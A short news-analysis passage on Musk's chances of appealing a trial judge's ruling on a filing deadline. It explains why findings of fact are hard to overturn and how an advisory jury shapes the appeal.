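Fortune reported that the judge suggested Musk might struggle to win an appeal on the filing deadline. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, and what Musk knew in 2020 is a question of fact. He would have a better chance arguing that she applied the wrong legal rule, for instance by treating the 2023 deal as part of an older claim. Because the jury was advisory, showing a flaw in its instructions would not be enough, and he would also have to show that the judge made the same mistake in her own decision.

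If he succeeded, the case would go back to Oakland with the main questions still open.
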